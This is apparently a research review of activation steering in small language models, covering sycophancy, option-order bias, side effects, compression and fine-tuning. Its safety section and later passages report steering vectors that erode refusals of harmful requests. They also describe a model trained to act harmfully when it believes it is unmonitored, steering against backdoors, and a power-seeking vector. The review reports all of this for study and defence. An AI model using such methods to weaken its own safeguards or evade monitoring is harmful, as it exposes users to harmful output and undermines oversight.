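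However, R1-Distill still gave many lure answers on base-rate and conjunction items. If its reasoning text overrode the vector, it did so without correcting the bias. That can happen if the text repeats the error, for example by treating a vivid description as decisive. The early direction would then affect the answer less than the text the model writes next.

A vector taken from the end of the prompt may also point the wrong way a few hundred tokens later. Liu and Sreedhar found that the separation between biased and unbiased cases changed during the reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without thinking, the directions from the two modes did not transfer to each other. Their paper presents these findings as diagnostics, not as evidence of distinct stages that cause the answer.

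A simpler explanation is that the steering was too weak. Liu and Sreedhar used a direction of length 1, so a strength of 5 adds a vector of length 5 whatever the size of the activation. That is half the length of an activation 10 units long, but only 2.5% of one 200 units long. Activations usually grow through the layers, so a strength that works at a middle layer may do very little at layer 31, which is at or near the end of this 32-layer model.

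Their further tests, which focused on the final answer, support the same conclusion. Steering again had no effect on the result, but it also barely changed the output probabilities while the model processed the prompt, so these tests can't show that the model resists steering.

Behaviour can also change abruptly with steering strength. *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) recommends trying many closely spaced strengths, because a few widely spaced ones can miss a tipping point. Gupta and colleagues needed strengths from 0.1 to 8 for five instruct models, so R1-Distill may need a different range from Llama.

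It's also possible that R1-Distill doesn't use the direction, even though a probe can read it. Training on reasoning texts could have left the old information in place while changing how the model reaches its answer. In that case, a stronger push along the same direction would eventually damage the model without correcting the bias.

More than one of these explanations may be right, and a different experiment could test each. To test whether the text outweighs the steering, researchers could give the steered and unsteered models the same finished reasoning and compare their answers. To test the steering strength, they could set it as a share of the activation's length and raise it until the output clearly changes. To test whether the model uses the direction, they could remove the component along it and see whether the lure rate falls.

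### What the negative result leaves open

Liu and Sreedhar draw a narrow conclusion. They say that a constant vector of this kind can fail in R1-Distill even though the bias is still readable, and they list four kinds of intervention that they have not ruled out:

- vectors with a calibrated strength that changes as the model writes
- steering at a broader set of layers
- steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more specific parts
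- nonlinear interventions, such as the Abstractors

Other work gives some reason to try these. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used 500 tasks to find directions for behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty in R1-Distill models, and controlled those behaviours by steering. But making a model backtrack more often changes how it reasons, which is easier to see in the text, and may be easier to achieve, than correcting its final judgement.

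Steering at every layer can also have large effects on reasoning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained vectors at every layer of four base models. On maths problems, these vectors matched the accuracy of full retraining and in several cases exceeded it. Training them took reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is much more work than training a probe. The vectors also amplified useful reasoning instead of removing a bias.

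Some evidence for vectors that adapt to the prompt comes from a larger model. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* examined how misleading hints affect MedGemma-27B, a medical model with 27 billion parameters. Choosing the vector according to the type of prompt worked better than using one vector throughout, but making the model resist the hints also made it lose some of what it otherwise retained.

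There is less evidence from other small reasoning models, and it is less encouraging. *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, a post in haliseker's personal newsletter, reports that steering did not reduce sycophancy in R1-Distill-Llama-8B or R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This agrees with Liu and Sreedhar's result on a different bias, but it doesn't show whether the vectors were too weak, out of date or unused. Until someone runs tests that distinguish these cases, the evidence for steering against a bias is better in instruct models.

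## What else changes when the vector is added

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. A steering vector that stops it from abandoning right answers may also stop it from correcting wrong ones. Lee measured both kinds of change in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 7B. The model answered a multiple-choice question, the user questioned the answer without giving a reason, and the model replied before choosing a final letter.

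Lee built the vector from questions that the model had first answered correctly, recording the activation at the end of the user's challenge. The vector was the average activation for answers the model kept minus the average for those it abandoned. Lee added it to Qwen3-4B at layer 18, with a strength of 8. As mentioned earlier, this cut abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero but also cut corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. If 66% of the first answers are right, as in Lee's main run with this model, the vector saves about 40 right answers per 1,000 questions and prevents about 42 corrections, which is why accuracy did not change.

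Random directions had no systematic effect in Qwen3-4B, so the learned direction did capture something, but it seems to have been a tendency to keep the current answer, right or wrong. Lee tried removing the part that the vector shared with a direction built from wrong answers and, separately, adding a direction for changing wrong answers. Both gave the same trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones.

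The results were weaker in the other models. In Qwen3-8B, the learned direction cut abandoned answers from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random directions of the same length also moved abandoning and correcting together. In OLMo-2 7B, Lee could not distinguish the learned direction from a random one. That run had only 300 questions, or about 30 abandoned answers at the model's usual rates, so it could have missed a modest effect.

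One remedy is to steer only when the first answer is right. Lee trained detectors to predict this from the model's activations, and they reached an AUROC of 0.81. Using them to decide when to steer raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. A perfect detector, which used the answer key, would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points. The vector could therefore be useful in Qwen3-4B if something else could identify the right answers, but a user who had that information would have little need for the vector.

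### Longer replies change the trade-off

Lee ran the steering tests on the Qwen models without letting them write any reasoning after the challenge, because steering long replies takes much more computation. In separate experiments without steering, the length of the reply made a large difference:

| Model and test | Reply limit, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
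|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (science questions) | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (science questions) | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

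Longer replies mainly increased corrections. Whether the user's challenge helps overall depends on both rates and on how many first answers were right:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge raises accuracy when a is below c/(c + k), where a is the accuracy of the first answers, c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers abandoned. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this break-even point is 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. Its first answers were 66% right, so the challenge slightly lowered accuracy with short replies and clearly raised it with long ones.

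This makes the steering result harder to apply to a model that can reason. If the vector cut both rates by the same proportions in long replies, the gain of 5.7 points would shrink to about 1.6, and steering would do real damage. But abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones may be easier to separate in long replies. Lee trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers that the model kept from those it corrected, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone with short replies but not with long ones, which suggests that abandoning and correcting no longer depended on the same signal in long replies. Nobody has yet steered the Qwen models with long replies.

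A test that doesn't let the model reason can also miss the problem entirely. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to give its final letter immediately, but it abandoned almost a fifth of its right answers in long replies.

### Agreement with true statements

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy can also make a model less likely to agree with true statements. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B each side of 25 topics and asked whether it agreed. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as whether cats or dogs are better, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took. On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it usually agreed only with the true side.

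Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement and added the result at layer 8. At a strength of 2, agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement with true statements, including that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% from 96%. The vector therefore largely distinguished between the two kinds of agreement, and on a subset of the items a random direction produced only a tenth of the difference.

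Testing only the false statements would have hidden this. The model agreed with fewer than 6% of them before steering, so agreement could hardly fall, and the vector would have looked precise.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the vector. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. Steering under the neutral prompt had almost no bias to correct, but even at half the main strength it lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

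The model's activations did distinguish sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. The two lay in largely different sets of directions, but the steering vector overlapped with both sets almost equally. Buchan describes such information as readable but not writable, at least with this kind of vector. The result comes from one model. In Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test what else it affected.

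Barzdukas and colleagues' vector against self-preference had the same problem, as did FairSteer's vector when used without its detector. The contrast used to build a vector nearly always includes more than the bias, and adding the vector changes all of it.

### Effects on other behaviours

Lee and Buchan each looked for one side effect. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for many in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, explaining in depth and admitting uncertainty, and built difference-in-means vectors for them in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Gemma-3-12B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths that left the text intact, and had another model score the replies on all 67 behaviours.

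Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model can't by itself explain the effects.

About 64% of the variation in side effects lay along a single axis, from short, plain answers to long, elaborate ones. A debiasing vector could easily include part of this axis, for example if the biased replies in its training data were shorter than the neutral ones. However, Ong and colleagues steered every token of the prompt and the reply, and none of their 67 targets was a preference for option A. A vector applied only to the last token before a one-letter answer can affect style much less.

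Similarity between vectors is a poor predictor of these effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best alternative measure explained 23%. One reason is that two vectors can have opposite effects on each other's traits. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Any measure of similarity has the same value whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict both effects. The researchers' own method, which estimates how a vector changes as it passes through later layers, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68–78% of cases, which could help a user decide what to test first.

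Prompts have side effects too, but perhaps smaller ones. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making replies express a given concept, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its 15 measures included fluency, general knowledge, maths, refusals and social bias. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall, and stronger steering generally caused more of them. When the prompts were in languages other than English, the intended effect often survived, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant. Adding a concept is a different task from removing a bias, so a debiasing vector might compare better, but it would still need to be tested against a prompt on both bias and side effects.

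The kind of test also affects how much damage a trial finds. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. They found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A written answer takes hundreds of tokens, and the vector usually affects all of them, whereas choosing a letter takes only one.

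### Why the strength matters

Part of the explanation is geometric. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* explains that adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. The two change at different rates. Suppose an activation is 10 units long and the steering vector is one unit long, at right angles to it. A strength of 1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and barely changes its length. A strength of 10 turns it by 45 degrees, and a strength of 100 by 84 degrees.

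Many models rescale each activation to a standard size before the next block uses it. At a strength of 100, the original activation then contributes only about a tenth as much as before, and the steering vector makes up the rest. A moderate strength shifts what the model computes from the prompt, but a very high strength mostly replaces it. In Buchan's experiment, replies remained mostly valid up to a strength of 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at a strength of 4.

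Answers can also change abruptly when the scores change smoothly. If D is the lead of option A over option B before steering, and each unit of strength changes that lead by k, then

lead of A = D + αk

With k = −1, a question where A leads by 0.2 switches to B just above a strength of 0.2, and one where A leads by 3 switches just above 3. Testing only strengths of 0, 2 and 4 would show that both had switched by 4, but not how little steering the first needed. At a strength of 4, the model would strongly favour B on the first question.

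In CBMAS, Ismail and colleagues base their evidence for such tipping points on GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, and a vector for reassuring replies. The score difference rose with the vector's strength, while random vectors and vectors at right angles to the learned one had almost no effect. The tipping point was near a strength of zero, so the model had hardly any preference to begin with. They measured only the next token. The experiment is a useful demonstration of the method, but it doesn't estimate how often a debiasing vector has an abrupt effect in a current model.

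Making a vector stronger may change its effect instead of increasing it. Hewitt showed this with a vector that steered a model on four tasks, each at a different strength. At each strength, the vector affected only the task chosen for that strength. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each worked for their own task, but adding them together steered the model on an unrelated third task. A user who adds a vector against hints to a vector against option A therefore can't assume that the result will reduce both biases.

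### Whether the direction is the bias

Hewitt's two experiments are counterexamples to both parts of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. The first part is that moving further along a direction means more of the concept, and the second is that combinations of concepts are sums of their directions. Researchers rely on this hypothesis when they speak, as they often do, of "the sycophancy direction" or "the bias direction" as if the model stored the bias there.

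One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, whereas a difference in means comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is no more natural, and that vectors found by optimisation generally steer better. Ordinary vectors may still behave more predictably. Ong and colleagues found that their effect grew almost linearly with strength, within the range where text stayed intact. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear.

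There is also evidence that a vector can work without representing the bias itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors built for particular tasks with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the right task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four other directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three non-random directions not built for the task had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. With only a random control, the Qwen vector would have appeared specific to its task.

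The same experiments included a test that would work well for studying option-order bias. The researchers kept the task the same but swapped the output labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse, as would be expected if the vector pushed towards particular output words more than towards the task itself. A debiasing vector that pushes towards the letter B, whatever B stands for, would fail this test in the same way.

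Harabor and colleagues found that a direction taken from a probe switched off backdoors no better than random directions did. The probe was built from a few questions that an earlier study had used to detect hidden behaviour.

Steering can still work even if the vector doesn't match a concept inside the model. A user who wants fewer complaints wrongly sorted under A needs a vector that reliably has this effect at the chosen strength, without unacceptable harm elsewhere. Hewitt acknowledges that additive steering and linear probes work well, and concludes that researchers should rely on strong evaluations instead of the hypothesis. The claim that a direction is the bias matters only when someone uses it to predict something untested, such as the effect of a higher strength or of two vectors together.

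### Safety

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can weaken its safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data for three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made them write in JSON, a format for structured data. The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests. With the first vector, the share that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully rose from 2% to 38.5%, which is partly to be expected because the vector was designed to reduce refusals. The JSON vector was unrelated to safety, but it still raised the share in Llama-2-7B from zero to 11.5%.

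Xiong and colleagues suggest that the first few words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses. The steered and unsteered models differed most in how likely these words were. A vector that makes a reply more likely to open with a bracket, as JSON does, also makes it less likely to open with an apology, and the model then continues from that opening.

Testing a steered model with ordinary harmful requests may not reveal damage to its safety. According to *STR* (2026), Goyal and Daumé found that steering could preserve general abilities and normal refusals while making models less robust to adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a similar difference in Qwen2.5-7B. At a steering strength of 1, harmful answers rose by 0.6 percentage points on ordinary harmful requests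 but by more than 20 points with some adversarial prompts.

Li and Kasneci also found that much of this cost can be avoided. They searched for a direction r of length 1 whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusals, while keeping the intended effect and not causing refusals of harmless requests. The corrected vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r

The tests covered vectors for three behaviours, including seeking power, in two small models and one with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across plain and adversarial prompts.

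| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept about 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly increased it in the other two models. They raised refusals of harmless requests by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors. But finding the direction requires an extra round of optimisation for each vector, with harmful, harmless and task-related prompts, which makes steering less simple.

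Removing the known refusal direction helped much less, so checking a vector's similarity to that direction is a poor substitute for testing refusals. Earlier work cited by Li and Kasneci found that this similarity predicts the damage, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity and the measured effect on refusals.

None of these vectors targeted a mechanical bias, so the size of the risk from a debiasing vector is unknown. The risk may also depend on whether the vector is added or subtracted. In the two Qwen models, harm came mainly from adding the vector, and subtracting it often made them safer, but in Llama both did harm.

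### Checks for a sound trial

Besides the four conditions for calling a bias removed, these results suggest several checks for anyone testing a debiasing vector:

1. Measure the useful behaviour closest to the bias. For hints, that means including correct hints. For a user's challenge, it means counting corrected answers as well as abandoned ones. The user with the complaints should report accuracy separately for complaints that belong under A.
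2. Include prompts that don't trigger the bias, in the proportion expected in real use.
3. Use more than one kind of control. Besides several random vectors of the same length, try vectors built for unrelated tasks and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. Lee first found a cosine similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning and correcting, but shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9, and Lee withdrew the measurement.
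4. Try many closely spaced strengths, with both signs, and report the bias and the side effects at each. Choose the strength on one set of prompts and report the results on another.
5. Test the replies that users will actually get. If the model will reason, let it finish. If it will write to customers, have people or another model grade the text, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't show whether the writing has become worse.
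6. Check general ability. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of standard benchmarks and a measurement of perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probabilities to well-written text.
7. Measure refusals of harmful requests, both plain and adversarial, and of harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes.
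8. Run the simpler alternatives on the same questions and give them the same checks. For option order these are calibration and rotation, and for sycophancy a neutral prompt. A prompt won't always be enough, since telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect in Lee's experiment.

The number of questions matters for all of these. If a model switches away from 6% of its right answers, a test with 300 right answers will include only about 18 such cases. That is too few to distinguish a vector that prevents a third of them from one that has no effect.

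## How far and how long the effect holds

A steering vector affects a model only while someone is adding it. Once the user switches it off, the bias returns on the next new prompt. Storing the vector in the weights removes the need to keep adding it, but then it acts on every prompt.

A vector can also stop working while it is still switched on. The user with the complaints might build one from complaints about deliveries and then use it on complaints about refunds, or load a compressed copy of the model to save memory. Such changes could break the vector for different reasons:

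- With new wordings, datasets or tasks, part of the vector may be irrelevant, because it represents more than the bias.
- In long answers and conversations, the model draws on its own earlier text, which can outweigh the vector or add to its side effects.
- Fine-tuning and compression change the activations on which the user measured the vector.
- In a separately trained model, the numbers in an activation have different meanings, so the same direction is unlikely to represent the same thing.

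### Effects that reverse on some questions

A vector can fail even on questions very similar to those used to build it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this question by question. They used 40 datasets, mostly about models' personas and attitudes, in which one of two answers shows a certain behaviour and the other doesn't. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and the larger Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they computed

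m = score(answer with the behaviour) − score(answer without it)

They did this at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line. They call its slope steerability, and it measures how much m rises per unit of strength. If m is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 0.5 and the vector works as intended. If m is 1.2, 1 and 0.8 at the same strengths, the slope is −0.2 and the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

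The slopes varied widely within every dataset and were negative for some questions. In several datasets, nearly half were negative. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B on 36 of these datasets. At a strength of 1, m fell for about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures include every fall, however small, so the share of answers that changed for the worse must be lower.

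Some of the variation came from the option letters. In some datasets the vector worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was under A, and in others when it was under B, even though Tan and colleagues had put that answer under each letter equally often. Calibration can't correct this, because it doesn't change how far the vector shifts the scores. A vector against option A might work well when the right category is under B and badly when it is under D, so the results for each letter are worth checking separately.

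Braun and colleagues found that two measurements predict how reliable a vector will be. The first is how closely the activation difference in each training pair matches the direction of the average difference. The second is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the vector. Braun's thesis reports the same two predictors. Users can calculate both from the training activations alone, before steering the model.

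The number of examples also affects how stable a vector is. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 examples but were almost identical between samples of 200 to 500, with cosine similarities above 0.99. A stable vector can still be unreliable, because adding examples doesn't help if their differences point in many directions.

### Vectors trained on a single example

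Some researchers train the vector on a single example instead of averaging activations. They adjust it until the model becomes much more or much less likely to write a chosen text after one particular prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about a 2025 paper by Dunefsky and Cohan, describes how well such vectors work on other prompts.

One test used a model trained to choose harmful actions in role-play scenarios when the prompt suggested nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding this vector made the model choose the harmful action in 93.4% of the scenarios where it had behaved well, and subtracting it corrected 83.4% of the harmful choices.

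The researchers trained 24 vectors to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests. The best succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. A user would therefore need more labelled examples to find a good vector, which removes part of the advantage of training on a single example.

*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) proposes using, as the single training example, a question that the model answers correctly only some of the time. The resulting vector reduced false statements about images outside the training data.

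Neither study tested a mechanical bias, and this method seems poorly suited to correcting option-order bias. If the one training complaint belongs under B, a vector that makes "B" more likely will fully correct the model's answer. That example alone can't distinguish a model that ignores the order of the options from one that now prefers B.

### New wordings, datasets and tasks

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen, and fragile for several behaviours.

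Vectors transferred somewhat better between two kinds of prompt when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on both. The correlation was weak, but it suggests a problem for debiasing, because people steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do, and vectors may be less likely to transfer in those cases.

Changing the task can weaken a vector further. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports on 36 vectors for traits of style and character, built from prompts designed to bring out each trait. The vectors lost much of their effect when the model had to summarise texts or write emails.

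Unbalanced training data can make steering vectors less effective. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts from training data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The vectors pointed mostly towards that group, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and scored 46% lower on a steering test than vectors built from balanced data.

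Xenos and colleagues reduced the problem by filtering each vector, keeping only the part in directions along which the target concept's activations varied more than other concepts' did. The filtered vectors lost only 12% and were almost at right angles to the topic. If most of the complaints wrongly sorted under A are about deliveries, a simple difference in means could represent deliveries in the same way. Balancing the topics in both groups of prompts is the easiest precaution.

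The direct evidence on whether bias reduction carries over to other datasets is fairly encouraging. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tests whether a model's prediction about a person changes with the person's race. It builds vectors from pairs of texts in one dataset that differ in race, then applies them to another dataset. Unfairness fell significantly in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset. The size of the reduction depended on the quality of the pairs. Pairs written by a language model gave smaller reductions, but with little or no loss of accuracy.

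Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit also transferred well from short artificial scenarios to real CVs. Siddique and colleagues take gains on two tests other than BBQ as evidence that their vectors represent bias in general, though the gain on StereoSet was small. Vectors that weaken the model's representation of race may transfer better than vectors that push it towards a particular kind of answer, because a new task may not offer that answer. This is a conjecture, since no study has compared the two on the same tasks.

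### Long answers and reasoning

In a long answer, small differences early on can lead to very different text. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied this in four reasoning models, of which only R1-Distill-Llama-8B is small. They sampled ten answers to each prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, the model's decision varied between samples for 23% to 88% of prompts. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut.

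In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with a request in seven of ten samples after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to", and in four of ten after one that began "Alright, so I need to". With so few samples, the difference could be chance. The broader finding that the decision often forms during the reasoning is better supported.

This may also explain why Liu and Sreedhar's vector had no stable effect in the same model. Researchers often build vectors from finished answers, which already contain the behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues found that a probe trained on such answers was poor at predicting the model's eventual behaviour from the middle of its reasoning. Probes trained on the reasoning itself predicted the more likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy. But Liu and Sreedhar took their direction from activations before the reply, so this explanation only partly fits their experiment.

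The researchers' own method steers the text instead of the activations. The model writes several versions of each sentence, and a probe selects the one most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. In gpt-oss-20b, this worked on two tests where adding a vector did not. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was about as strong as a difference-in-means vector and damaged the text less, so vectors can evidently steer that model in some tasks. The six behaviours included sycophancy but not a preference for an option's position.

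### Conversations

Over a conversation, the effect of steering may fade as the earlier text grows, or it may persist while the model's output gets worse. The output can get worse because models store attention information from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it. If the user steers every token, each new token receives the vector and also draws on stored information that the vector has already changed.

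Xenos and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, while steering it towards one of five topics. The table shows the share of replies that were both on topic and fluent.

| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which also rescales activations | 52% | 37% |
| Filtered vector | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |

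The difference-in-means vector failed because the model began to repeat itself. With the filtered vector, the share of replies on topic rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from a loss of fluency. The researchers chose each method's settings using only the first reply, and the effect might have lasted longer at a lower strength.

An effect can also fade during a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small trained module that steers a model towards a concept. When ten requests were made in one conversation, the module scored 0.65 points lower in turns 2 to 10, on a scale from 0 to 2, than when the same requests were made separately. The effect of an ordinary instruction given only in the first turn faded more, and its score fell to 0.20 by turn 10, compared with 0.16 for no steering.

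Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared steering with a constant vector to two methods that act only when needed. They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are both much larger than a small model. A system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering had to counteract it. Both selective methods change an activation only when its component along the vector falls below a boundary. One sets the component to a fixed value. The other reflects it across the boundary, so with a boundary of 2, a component of 0.5 becomes 3.5.

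All three methods kept Llama honest over five turns and compassionate over ten. The constant vector caused the most repetition and the reflecting method the least. With the constant vector, Llama's replies also became less coherent in the ten-turn conversations. Selective steering probably holds up better because it leaves most tokens unchanged, so fewer side effects accumulate.

None of these conversations tested a bias. Whether the effect lasts through a conversation matters a great deal for an assistant that should resist a user's hints over a long exchange, but less for the user with the complaints, who can sort each one in a new prompt with a one-letter answer. A useful experiment would be to switch the vector off halfway through a conversation, as *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) did with vectors for empathy and negotiation in Llama-3.1-8B. The steered replies would remain in the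 conversation, so the bias might not return at full strength until the user starts a new one.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could stop a steering vector from working by moving the activations along its direction, by rotating that direction, or by giving the model another way to produce the same behaviour.

Herbster and colleagues tested whether an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B still worked on a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made the model less honest in general. On MASK, a test of honesty, the fine-tuned model scored 46.2%. The two selective methods raised this to 79.4% and 74.6%, nearly the same as the 81.2% and 75.5% they reached in the original model. Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction, but the scores show only that the old direction still works, which it could do even after a moderate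 rotation.

An edit stored in the weights can survive fine-tuning and still lose its effect. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, retraining all of a model's weights reversed at most 0.79% of the stored edit, yet the original behaviour sometimes returned substantially, apparently through a different mechanism. Confirming that the edit still works therefore requires measuring the behaviour again, not just checking the weights. Glass and colleagues recommend keeping the vector separate from the weights where possible, so that the user can recompute it after fine-tuning.

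These results concern large changes to a model, and lighter fine-tuning may have less effect. None of these studies fine-tuned a small model and then tested a debiasing vector made before the fine-tuning.

### After compression

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Models usually use 16 bits per weight, while two common formats, INT8 and NF4, use 8 and 4 respectively. Many people use quantisation to fit a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a laptop. Rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so a steering vector measured at full precision may no longer match the compressed model's activations.

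In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested how compression affects steering vectors against toxic language in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Of the behaviours covered in the compression studies, toxic language is the closest to a social bias. Compression to NF4 moved the average activations by 7–11% of their length, while INT8 moved them by only 2–3%. A difference-in-means vector recomputed on the NF4 model differed from the original by 11–13% of its length.

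Makarov applied the full-precision vector unchanged to the NF4-compressed models at three strengths. Toxicity was not significantly higher than with a recomputed vector, though the confidence intervals allow for an increase of up to 14%. A more elaborate method, which steers different tokens differently, removed 88–92% of the toxicity in the compressed models. The continuations were at most 50 tokens long, so the experiment didn't test whether compression causes problems in longer text.

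Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, studied steering for sentiment and reasoning length in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, recomputing the vectors at each precision. Cosine similarity with the full-precision vector was at least 0.989 for INT8 and 0.945 for NF4. Even at 0.945, a vector of the same length moves activations 94.5% as far in the original direction.

When steering changed sentiment by the same amount at each precision, the models lost practically the same accuracy on maths problems with INT8 compression as with none. The result for NF4 was inconclusive. NF4 compression alone lowered Mistral-7B's maths accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, a larger drop than steering caused.

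With or without compression, vectors for shorter reasoning worked only within a narrow range of strengths. They shortened the text by at most 12–30%, depending on the model, before stronger steering abruptly made the model produce nothing. Llama stayed reliable only at strengths between about −6 and 8, and Qwen between −40 and 40. A small shift caused by compression could matter if the chosen strength is close to one of these limits.

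Bhandari and Wade were still collecting data on sycophancy when they published. For option order, the user would also need to measure the bias itself again after compressing the model, because compression may change the preference the vector is meant to cancel. For example, NF4 compression raised toxicity in the unsteered Granite model by 12%.

### New versions and other families

"A new version" can mean a model trained further from the same weights or one trained from scratch. The difference matters for a steering vector because further training starts with the old directions in place, while there is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch to arrange its activations in the same way. Such a model may also have a different number of layers or longer activations, which would make it impossible to add the old vector.

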